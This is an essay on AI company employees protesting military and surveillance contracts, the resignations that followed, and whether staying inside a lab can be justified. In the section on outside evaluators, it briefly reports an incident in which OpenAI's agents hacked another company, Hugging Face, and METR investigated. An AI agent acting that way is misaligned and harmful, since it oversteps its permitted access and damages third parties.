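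Google publicly answered that Nimbus "is not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. That statement describes the contract's main purpose without setting a limit on what the customer may do. Breese notes that training materials leaked in 2022 indicated Israel's Ministry of Defense could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. The materials are evidence that the ministry had access to the tools, but they don't prove that it used them on anyone in Gaza.

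### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft employees also protested for more than a year, through a group called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. The review therefore could not have found some of the most important evidence, which weakened its conclusion.

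In August The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands, and the system could hold millions of calls. The reporters relied on leaked company documents and interviews with people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. Microsoft commissioned a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence to support parts of the report and had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense used.

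Smith credited The Guardian's reporting with giving Microsoft information it could not have obtained itself, since the company says it does not read customers' data. The timing supports him, because demonstrations had gone on since 2024 but the cut-off came only after the article, within two months. Employees may still have been essential, because some of the reporters' sources worked at Microsoft. The company might also have found the article easier to ignore if its own staff had not been camping outside its headquarters.

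Microsoft fired several protesters during the campaign, including two who had occupied Smith's office that August. It said they had broken company rules and caused safety concerns. Its other business with the Israeli military continued. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 quickly moved its data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped contributing to a surveillance programme that it had decided violated its terms of service, but the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded probably gained very little privacy.

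### OpenAI's rushed agreement

The protests of 2026 began in late February, when several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached. The letter asked both companies to stand with Anthropic and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signatories wanted to stop the labs from taking contracts that a rival had refused. Writing together made strategic sense because a company that refuses alone can expect to be replaced, but the Pentagon would have struggled to replace every leading supplier at once.

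OpenAI signed its own agreement on 27 February. Beatrice Nolan of Fortune reported that customers boycotted ChatGPT in response, and that Sam Altman apologised for the deal, called it "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March, the company added its stricter wording on surveillance.

OpenAI's revised wording is the clearest example from 2026 of a military contract changing after a protest. The revision took three days, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI would have made it without the protests. It is much less clear whose protest caused it, because employees, paying customers and lawyers who had found gaps in the published clauses all complained at the same time, and OpenAI had reason to listen to each of them.

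Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware at OpenAI, announced her resignation on 7 March. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Oreskovic, 2026, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*). She added that her decision to resign was "about principle, not people". Her complaint was about how OpenAI had decided on the Pentagon contract, and she could have made it even if she had found the final contract acceptable.

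OpenAI maintained that its contract contained the same firm limits that Anthropic had wanted. It also corrected reports about Kalinowski's job. According to its statement in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, which somebody else led, and was not a researcher. OpenAI therefore did not lose someone who trained its models, which matters for judging the effect of her departure. But the correction doesn't answer her complaint, much of which Altman had already conceded by calling the deal rushed.

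Her resignation also came five days after the new wording, so it can't have caused that change, although she may have argued for changes before she left. She gave up a senior post over a decision in which she had little part, and her contribution to the models on classified networks, if any, was probably very small.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* gives the most detailed public account of an employee's attempt to stop a military agreement. His efforts began with a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security. After its officers killed two people in January 2026, he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department, and he wanted the company to stop. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. Turner guessed that it would not change its position if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned either,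 because AI companies depend on a few people who are very hard to replace.

Turner concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini project. Dean had publicly criticised the immigration police and had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018. When Turner wrote to him in February, Dean suggested emailing Pichai and two other senior executives, none of whom replied.

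By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, and Turner's campaign shifted to that issue. He posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the industry to support Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He noted their names and contacted them privately, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.

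In March Dean and other AI professionals signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered it abandoning Maven, and that the brief added to their fear that it might back out again. If those officials were candid, the 2018 protest was still affecting Google's military business eight years later, through their doubts about the company rather than any rule at Google.

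Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a contract that Google could offer instead. It would have allowed uses such as missile defence but ruled out profiling people who were not suspected of anything and targeting without human control. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed them by no more than ten days. Managers could have overruled the body but would have had to disclose any such decisions to the company's AI staff once a year. Turner deliberately included some less important demands that Google could negotiate away.

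Dean did not take up the suggestion that he head the review body. In April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. He never received one. Meanwhile, senior managers had been assuring him that Google would not sign an unrestricted deal.

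Over 600 employees, including Turner, then signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Newspapers reported on 27 April that Google had signed a deal for such work.

Like any such account, his is one-sided. People he criticises may have argued against the deal in private, and he says he knew of one senior person who worked hard to stop it. But his failure is informative because he tried so many methods. He had popular support, a specific proposal reviewed by legal experts, and access to the laboratory's chief executive, yet the agreement contained no binding limit on autonomous weapons or surveillance. At most, he and his colleagues may have delayed it.

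Dean left Google by early August. Turner welcomed this as a way of honouring the 2018 pledge, but no public statement links the departure to the Pentagon deal, so it would be a mistake to count Dean among those who resigned in protest.

### The resignations that followed

People kept signing the April letter after the deal, and it had about 1,000 names by early May. Google responded with a memo saying that it "proudly" worked with the US military and planned to continue. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, said publicly that he was "ashamed". Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with democratic governments, and told staff that its AI principles had not changed. This last claim is hard to accept, since Google had deleted two specific promises from the principles the year before.

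René Mayrhofer, who had joined Google in 2017 to direct Android security, told colleagues on 18 May that he was leaving. He called himself a pacifist and said he would not work for armies engaged in offensive warfare, though he regarded strictly defensive action as somewhat different, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). He also objected that Google had abandoned its carbon-neutrality goal and that top managers now made such decisions without debate. He had been willing to work for Google in 2017, when it had published fewer promises about weapons than it had by 2018 but listened more to its staff.

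Mayrhofer stayed until the end of August to hand over his projects, but immediately stopped any work on AI systems that the Pentagon agreement might cover. That way he could help his successor keep phones secure without adding anything to the military's AI, and others with long notice periods could do the same. Leaving was also easier for him than for most of his colleagues. He is a professor at an Austrian university and told them that he did not depend on Google financially, TechSpot reports.

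Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, used AI to route electricity more efficiently, work far removed from warfare. She joined in 2023 without knowing about Nimbus and learned of it while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how a team devoted to using AI for good could avoid mentioning it. A senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She began sharing news articles in internal channels, and told Breese that posts containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a policy against aggressive language.

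Liguori stopped working when the Pentagon agreement became public, and used up sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human". She wrote that she could imagine a world in which AI helped to decarbonise electricity grids, "but it's not this world" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had come to describe her job as "building the nice face of the devil". She objected more to her team making the company look better than it was than to the possibility that her code might reach a battlefield.

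That is also a contribution, but a weak one. Google does not need a power-grid project to sell Gemini to the Pentagon. Liguori's work might have helped recruit idealistic engineers, some of whom then improved the general model, but tracing that effect to any particular harm would be almost impossible.

### The right to criticise Google

Liguori's resignation contributed to one concrete change. Google's contracts with DeepMind staff in Britain forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. After she and another researcher resigned in October over military work, colleagues checked their contracts and began to protest. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that Google would drop the restriction for new employees but keep it in existing contracts. The next day, Breese reported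 that an executive had told British staff that Google would not enforce the restriction against people who criticised it after leaving.

The concession is only a promise not to enforce a clause, which is weaker than deleting it, and it doesn't permit anyone to publish confidential documents. British law already protected some whistleblowers regardless of their contracts, but it mostly covers disclosures about things like crimes or dangers to health. An engineer who thought a lawful military contract was wrong might have had no protection. The change could allow her to speak publicly about it when she resigns.

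Google also had clear reasons to give way on the clause and not on the Pentagon agreement. The clause earned the company nothing, no customer wanted it, and enforcing it against a young mother who had resigned on principle would have looked terrible.

Some DeepMind staff have sought more lasting power through a trade union. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of them in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's military sales. Under British law, an employer forced to recognise a union only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. A lawful strike must be mainly about the workers' own employment, so staff could not strike mainly over a sale to the Pentagon. But a union could ask for a right to refuse military projects without punishment. Google might find that easier to grant than an end to the contracts, and it would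 help an engineer who would otherwise have to work on the filter team or lose her job.

### Why employees have less leverage

The 4,000 employees who signed the Maven letter were nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 then at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 1,000 who signed the 2026 letter were about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 employed at the end of 2025. The drop exaggerates any change in opinion, because many employees never heard about the later letter. Laura Nolan told Beatrice Nolan that Google learned from Maven to crack down on internal communication. It closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network, which had made the earlier protest easy to organise.

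She also blamed the job market. Technology companies have laid off staff to pay for AI, and some managers hope that AI will replace engineers altogether. Engineers can threaten to leave when they expect to find a better job within a week, but after watching their neighbours lose their jobs, they may not even sign a letter. Software engineers had rarely organised while employers were competing to please them, so they had few institutions to support them when conditions worsened.

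The contracts have become harder to oppose. Maven was one project with one purpose, and Google could drop it without changing anything else it sold. Under the 2026 agreement, protesters have no such project to ask managers to cancel. The only separate group at Google whose refusal would stop the work is the people who adapt filters and install the system.

Refusal has also become riskier for the company. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and drew some criticism from politicians. In 2026 a Google executive could reasonably fear a ban like Anthropic's, especially because Google was fighting the government in antitrust cases. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Employees who wanted it to refuse were asking it to take a much bigger risk than their predecessors had, while having less to offer in return.

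A small number of leading researchers have kept their leverage, because laboratories compete so fiercely for them that losing one can worry a chief executive more than a petition with a thousand names. Turner's plan relied on this, and its analysis of power was probably sound. The plan's weakness was that the people with the most influence also have the closest ties to the company, and nobody else can make them use that influence.

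### Separating the effect of protest from other causes

Protesters claim credit when a company changes course, and companies have reasons to deny it, since admitting that a protest worked would encourage more. Internal records would be more reliable than either account, but the nearest thing available is Greene's remark to staff. Emails could settle whether protest changed Google's decision on Maven if they showed that executives planned to drop it before the letter appeared, or that they meant to renew it until the week people began to resign.

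In February 2019, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to supply headsets to the US Army. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies. The protest came only eight months after Google gave up Maven, and engineers were still in great demand, so the job market can't explain the different result. But the headset contract was worth far more than Maven's $9 million, and Microsoft had a long history of selling to the military. Both facts suggest that Google's employees succeeded partly because Google gave up little by dropping Maven.

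With enough cases, one could estimate how often protest leads a company to drop a contract. Suppose that companies sign 100 military contracts and employees protest against 20 of them. The companies drop five of those 20 and eight, or 10%, of the other 80. At that rate, they would probably have dropped two of the 20 without any protest, so the protests might explain the other three. This method has a serious weakness, because employees don't choose their targets at random. If they concentrate on small, embarrassing contracts that executives already regret, the estimate is too high. If they focus on the largest and most controversial contracts, it may be too low.

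The causes of delays are even harder to establish. Google signed its classified agreement two months after OpenAI. Turner's campaign and the legal brief may have slowed the deal, but so may ordinary haggling over price, or Google's wish to see what happened to Anthropic. Dated drafts of the contract would show whether negotiations paused after Dean signed the brief. Messages in which Pentagon officials asked for reassurance that Google's employees would not revolt again would also suggest that protest contributed to the delay.

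Even a proven delay at one company may make little difference to the military. The Pentagon says it needed only about seven months to move most of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers. If replacing a whole laboratory takes about that long, one engineer's resignation from a laboratory that keeps its contract will rarely delay military work by more than a few days, unless she has a skill that nobody else has or tells the public something it did not know.

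## Can staying be justified?

If one resignation rarely delays military work by more than a few days, an employee may do more good by staying. But she will also keep contributing to work she thinks is wrong, perhaps for years. Doctors and aid workers often face a similar choice between helping a wrongdoer a little and abandoning the people he controls.

### Complicit and still right

Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to someone else's wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, but that the contribution is still wrong in itself. Both can be true of the same act, as when a woman misses a friend's wedding to drive an injured stranger to hospital. She has made the right choice, but she has still broken her promise to attend and owes her friend an apology.

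Suppose an aid agency can feed the civilians in a warlord's territory only if it lets him take some of its food. It brings in 100 tonnes a month and he takes 10. At half a kilogram per person per day, the other 90 tonnes feed 6,000 civilians, and his share feeds about 670 fighters. If the fighters raid a village, the agency has contributed to the raid. To decide whether to continue, it has to estimate how much of the raiding happens only because of its food, since the fighters might otherwise steal food from the same civilians. It also has to keep updating the estimate, because the warlord may want 40 tonnes next month.

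People with the same evidence can disagree about whether to stay. In the Rwandan refugee camps that Lepora and Goodin discuss, perpetrators of the genocide were diverting aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps in late 1994, while the Belgian and Dutch sections stayed into 1995.

AI researchers will often find it hard to show that staying is the only way to achieve the good they want. An aid worker may be able to reach civilians only by dealing with a warlord, but a researcher who wants to make models safer might be able to do so at a university or another company. If she could do the work 80% as well elsewhere, only the remaining 20% counts in favour of staying.

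Goodin (2013), in *Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's "On Complicity & Compromise"*, asks why a doctor should not treat a torture victim who wants treatment, even if treatment lets the torturers resume sooner. The patient bears the risk and can accept it. By contrast, civilians near a target have not asked a researcher to stay at an AI laboratory, and most of them gain nothing if she does.

In his review of Lepora and Goodin's book, Hugo Slim notes that some readers will find it too consequentialist. Someone who believes, like Oderberg and Watt, that certain kinds of help are always wrong will not accept a greater good as a defence. But Slim thinks the book is mainly about recognising early that one has "a case to answer". On this view, a researcher needs a justification as soon as she contributes to a wrong, even if her contribution is small.

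Complicity can grow slowly. Goodin describes people who make one small compromise after another, each time telling themselves it was the only way to pursue some worthy project of their own. Lepora and Goodin also consider how often a person contributes. An engineer who improves a military model every month for five years has contributed sixty times, and a reason that justified the first contribution may not justify the rest.

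### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of this choice. A dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes her slow to leave, which gives voice time to work.

Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways remained bad even though lorries were taking their business. He concluded that the customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and that the railway's managers could tolerate losing them because the state would cover any deficit. Similarly, if everyone who objects to an AI laboratory's Pentagon contract leaves, nobody will be left to object to the next one.

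However, managers can safely ignore an employee who will never leave. Hirschman thought the possibility of exit made voice stronger, as long as people didn't leave too readily. An employee's managers have to believe she might resign, even if she never threatens to. They are more likely to believe it if she has savings, another job offer, or colleagues who would leave with her, and less likely if she has repeatedly accepted decisions she called unacceptable.

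Organisations can also make dissent harmless by giving dissenters a regular role. Hirschman drew on an account by James Thomson, a former official, of how Lyndon Johnson's government treated critics of the Vietnam War. When Johnson's aide Bill Moyers arrived at a meeting, the president would greet him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what Moyers would say, so they could discount it and still feel they had heard both sides. A safety researcher who repeats the same warning before every release may end up in the same role.

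Employees have more influence when they speak together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. People outside the companies could not have spoken with the same authority about how close the companies were to automating research. But the request went to a government, and some company leaders agreed with it, so the signatures are poor evidence that managers would listen to a similar statement against a contract they wanted.

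An employer can also quickly take away an employee's chance to object from inside. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to speaking out. The three dispute this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and can't tell which conduct is still acceptable. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, someone who stays in order to object later should allow for the chance that she will no longer work there by then.

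### The seat at the table

Demis Hassabis has made the best-known argument for influence from inside. He first tried to protect DeepMind's technology formally, by giving the laboratory a separate legal structure with a partly independent board. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes what Hassabis later told his biographer. Hassabis had wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, one that didn't depend on anybody's goodwill, but decided to work on "creating real trust" with Google instead. He wanted to be "at the table" to help decide safety questions as they came up.

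There is a good case for this approach. Nobody can write rules for every future product, and Google's 2018 promise about weapons already had a gap for general-purpose models. An executive who understands the technology can respond to cases the rules missed. Hassabis also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis, and OpenAI's experience partly supports this doubt. Its board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days because employees and investors backed him.

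Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table when Google negotiated with the Pentagon, yet the agreement contains none of the binding terms the objectors wanted. Some employees say they should stay to steer the company, and Turner answers, "What steering?" If they could not win one binding term on such a clear issue, he sees little reason to expect more on the next. He adds that an executive faces the same pressure as a board member, but also owns shares in the company, is friends with the other people in the room, and does not have to publish his reasons.

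Andreas Kirsch reached the same conclusion independently in "Trust is not Governance", an essay he wrote while still working at DeepMind. Elsewhere he has summarised DeepMind's record. An independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. It met once, informally, in 2015, and the company then effectively abandoned it. The promises in Google's 2018 principles lasted longer, but Google had dropped them before it signed the Pentagon contract, which Kirsch calls the "litmus test" of Hassabis's bet on trust.

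This record counts against relying on trust, which did not prevent the contract, but also against relying on formal safeguards, since the board and the published principles failed first. Turner therefore wants stronger safeguards, such as binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that managers can't quietly dissolve. Pichai had already refused Hassabis something of this kind, so in practice Hassabis may have had to choose between influence from inside the company and no influence.

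Hassabis's defenders can also say that insiders do much of their good out of public view. If he talked Google out of a worse contract, the public would never know. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but says that Google's terms were "near the floor of what I imagined possible". Hassabis may have had more effect on other decisions, such as Google's withdrawal from the drone competition, though nobody has shown that he was responsible for it.

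The missing terms are evidence, but not proof, that Hassabis lacked real influence. Suppose someone initially thought he was equally likely to have real influence or none, and expected a 60% chance of a binding term if he had it and a 10% chance if he didn't. When the contract arrives without one, her estimate that he has influence should fall from 50% to about 31%. If she thinks Pentagon resistance would have limited the chance to 30% even if he had real influence, her estimate should fall to about 44%. However, Google could also have refused to sign, which didn't require the Pentagon's agreement.

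The defence that staying prevents harm is much weaker if no outcome could count against it. An executive who believes his private objections prevent harm could keep dated notes of what he opposed and what changed, and let an auditor read them. He could also say in advance which result would show he had failed.

Trust between individuals is also hard to pass on. By November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu was leading Google DeepMind, and he may not have the same understanding with Pichai or want to use it for the same purpose. Most employees, such as pretraining researchers, do not attend the meetings where executives approve military contracts, so they can't use Hassabis's argument without explaining whom they influence and how.

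### Safety work and the larger risk

Some researchers stay because they think advanced AI could kill everyone, and that reducing this risk matters more than any one contract. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith explains why he joined the company in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. He thinks AI poses a substantial risk to humanity's survival and supports restraint in developing it, but he concluded, with some uncertainty, that working inside a leading laboratory might be the most useful thing he could do. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argues that a careful company can develop cheap safety measures that its rivals then adopt. He thinks several competitors would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out of the race, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring its staff.

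Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, reaches the opposite conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), an appeal to researchers he had trained or influenced. He argues that no company or country is prepared to build much more powerful systems safely. He also thinks that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with their company's main goal of making the next model easier to release. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved.

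Bengio's reason for leaving is the risk of catastrophe, not military use, so his argument would be just as strong if Google cancelled its Pentagon contract. It gives little support to a researcher who objects to the contract but thinks AI will probably remain under control. Rejecting his forecast also does not answer the objection to military work. The two concerns do overlap, because a model on a classified network may have fewer trained people watching it for deception.

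Bengio grants the best argument against his own advice, which is that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Carlsmith and Karnofsky made their cases before his appeal, but they would add that the race continues when careful people leave it. Bengio can answer that careful people who stay also make the race look acceptable, and that they now have somewhere else to go. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Because he is recruiting for LawZero, he has an interest in whether researchers leave their labs, but the jobs it offers also make his advice easier to follow.

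This dispute is hard to settle because it depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If a safety researcher lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, she saves 800 of the world's eight billion people in expectation. That would outweigh almost any share of military harm plausibly attributable to her. But if she could do 80% as much good at LawZero, staying saves only 160 more people than leaving. And if there is a 45% chance that her work instead raises the risk by the same amount, because it helps the company release dangerous models sooner, the expected number saved by her work falls from 800 to 80. A researcher who likes her job can easily choose estimates that justify staying.

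Joe Benton faced the same choice at Anthropic. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, because he thinks the public won't support restraint unless it can see what the companies are doing.

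Outside evaluators still need help from people inside the lab. When METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, its technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired. If everyone like him resigned, METR would have a harder time getting good answers. Helping evaluators is a better reason to stay than a general wish to be useful, because it is a specific task that nobody outside the lab could do.

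The argument for staying to reduce the risk of extinction also covers only work that serves that purpose, such as studying deception in models or answering METR's questions. It doesn't give a researcher a reason to help an army's model refuse less often.

### A worse successor

An employee may also stay because she expects a less scrupulous person to replace her. Her replaceability doesn't remove her complicity, but it can still affect what she ought to do. But believing oneself better than the alternative can justify almost anything. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026, thinks this is happening to the whole company. If employees believe that Anthropic is the most responsible laboratory, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety to do so.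 According to Zarkesh, the company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

Hirschman noticed a similar trap for individuals. When an organisation does serious public harm, a loyal member may feel more obliged to stay as it gets worse, because she believes somebody has to prevent the worst. She takes any improvement as a sign that her presence is working and any decline as a sign that the organisation needs her more than ever, so she has no way of discovering that she should leave.

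A researcher who stays because she believes her successor would do more harm can test that belief by asking what she did in the past year that the successor would not have done. Perhaps she blocked a release, or refused to remove a filter and persuaded her manager to keep it. If she can't think of anything, she has so far acted much as her successor would have.

Nate Soares, who has long warned about the risk of extinction from AI, sets a higher standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than a competitor. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary. For an employee worried about military use, this might mean supporting a law on mass profiling, so that the next laboratory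 doesn't have to choose between a contract and its principles.

### Good products, families and visas

General-purpose models also help doctors, students and programmers, and a researcher may feel that these benefits outweigh the military harm. The benefits are a good reason to build such models but a weaker reason to accept a particular military contract, because a laboratory could usually go on serving hospitals without selling to an army. But if the researcher can't change the contract, and no laboratory without one could use her skills nearly as well, the good her work does in other uses can justify a remote contribution to the harm.

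Good work can also serve a bad customer in ways that are easy to miss. *Mopping Up, Keeping Down, and Propping Up*, a chapter on aid agencies under authoritarian governments, distinguishes three dilemmas. An agency may clean up problems the government caused, help it keep certain groups down by following biased instructions about who gets aid, or strengthen it by going along with its political interests. A safety engineer who repairs the worst failures of a badly used military model faces the first dilemma. One who helps a police force apply an unfair watch list faces the second. Sofia Liguori described something close to the third when she complained that her work on electricity made Google look better.

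Family and visa problems usually excuse staying without justifying it. A justification shows that an act was the right thing to do, while an excuse shows that someone deserves less blame for a wrong. In the United States, a foreign engineer on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. If she has a child in school and a husband whose visa depends on hers, she deserves less blame for staying than a wealthy executive would.

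However, this excuse weakens as the danger to her decreases, such as when she gets permanent residence or saves enough to live on for a year. It can cover staying in a general research job, but may not cover agreeing to adapt targeting software if she could decline and keep her position. Her dependence on the job also weakens her objections, because her manager knows she can't easily leave. She may do better to object as part of a group and let colleagues with more security sign first.

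### What a person who stays owes

Even a justified contribution to harm involves a wrong, so a researcher who stays has duties that an uninvolved person doesn't. She should first have a specific aim, one that depends on her being there and that a colleague could tell whether she has achieved. "Being a good influence" is too vague for anyone to tell whether she has failed. She might try to get the company to appoint an employee with a security clearance who can review military use, or finish a method for detecting deception that other laboratories can use.

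She also needs a date to review her decision, perhaps six or twelve months away. If she writes down her aim and her reasons now, she will be less likely to change them later to fit whatever happened. She might give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in the industry. Zarkesh talked to hundreds of people outside Anthropic in the three months after leaving and was surprised by how much this changed their own view of the company. An employee can have some of those conversations before her review, while she still works at the lab and can act on what she hears.

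A researcher who stays should refuse the tasks closest to the harm. A pretraining researcher can decline a transfer to the military filter team, and an engineer can decline to work alongside targeting staff. People whose job is to notice or stop misuse are an exception, since they may have to work close to it. But they should have real power to report what they find or halt the work, because otherwise they may only make the project look better supervised than it is.

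Finally, she should be open about how staying harms other people. Goodin thinks that when a greater good justifies contributing to a bad result, it is equally wrong to deny the contribution or the justification. An honest employee can say that she thinks the contract is wrong, that her work improves the model it covers, and that she is staying until June to finish a particular project. Turner similarly asks people who pledged not to support autonomous weapons to explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit.

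Some employees have been open in this way. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, important colleagues who were staying endorsed his warning publicly. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed, has said publicly that he thinks the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10%. Speaking openly about a classified contract is riskier because revealing its details may be illegal, but an employee can still state her own objection without revealing anything secret.

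An employee should also be open about money, because valuable shares give her a strong reason to find her own arguments for staying convincing. Commenters on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* disagreed about whether safety researchers should refuse shares. One thought it important for somebody in Carlsmith's position to have as few financial conflicts as possible. Another replied that a warning may be more credible from a person who stands to lose money if others act on it. That applies to warnings, but shares make an employee less credible when she says that staying is justified, so she should at least tell her listeners what she would lose by leaving.

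## What evidence should make a researcher leave?

A researcher who plans to stay until June to finish a project should also know what evidence would make her leave sooner. She is unlikely to get proof that a deployment is harmful. If the model runs on a classified network, she may see only a changed contract, a manager's evasive answer and a newspaper story she can't check. Philosophers and professional bodies have written standards for employees in roughly this position, but most of them cover when to accuse an employer publicly, not whether to keep working there.

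### What existing standards ask for

The philosopher Richard De George wrote the best-known standard for when engineers may or must go public about unsafe products. Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions* quotes the original wording. An engineer may go public if the product will do serious harm, she has told her superiors, and she has tried every other channel in the company, including the board of directors. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

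A later version, in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, also covers harmful policies and requires an employee to use only as many internal procedures as the danger makes reasonable. Both changes help an AI researcher, because a model that finds targets as its designers intended isn't a defective product, and a company may sign a contract before she can reach its board. But she will rarely have a duty to speak out under either version, because she can't get documents out of a classified network or show that publicity would stop an army.

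Michael Davis, another philosopher, thinks De George's approach doesn't fit the people we admire for blowing the whistle. They often suffer badly for it, although we don't normally expect anyone to make huge sacrifices for strangers. Some of them reveal wrongs that injure nobody, and many fail to prevent the harm. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing seven astronauts. Boisjoly then testified to a presidential commission, too late to save them. Davis thinks he still had to testify, because otherwise his own work would have helped his employer to mislead the commission.

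Davis therefore grounds the duty in the employee's own complicity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains, she must speak if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. She doesn't need to expect success. In a 1996 version of the theory, Davis added that these beliefs must be true and that she must have good grounds for them. Davis still requires less evidence than De George, who requires documents, because an employee may have good grounds that she couldn't show to anyone else.

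Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the conditions and the Challenger case. Davis's theory also has an odd gap for AI researchers. It applies only to people who still work at the firm, presumably because someone who leaves stops contributing. But a researcher's earlier improvements stay in the model after she resigns, so if complicity is what creates a duty to speak, part of that duty should remain.

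*The Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists* (Gustafsson, Rydén and colleagues, 1984), much of which is reprinted in Fawcett's *The ethics of science and scholarship* (1994), requires much less proof. It was written for individual researchers, with modern warfare particularly in mind. Each scientist must sincerely try to judge the possible consequences of her research, make that judgment known, and refrain from work she considers unethical. Other scientists should support colleagues who stop. The code describes predicting consequences as "sometimes impossible", yet it requires no evidence beyond the scientist's own sincere judgment. That standard suits a decision about her own work, but it gives her no way to tell a careful judgment from a hasty one.

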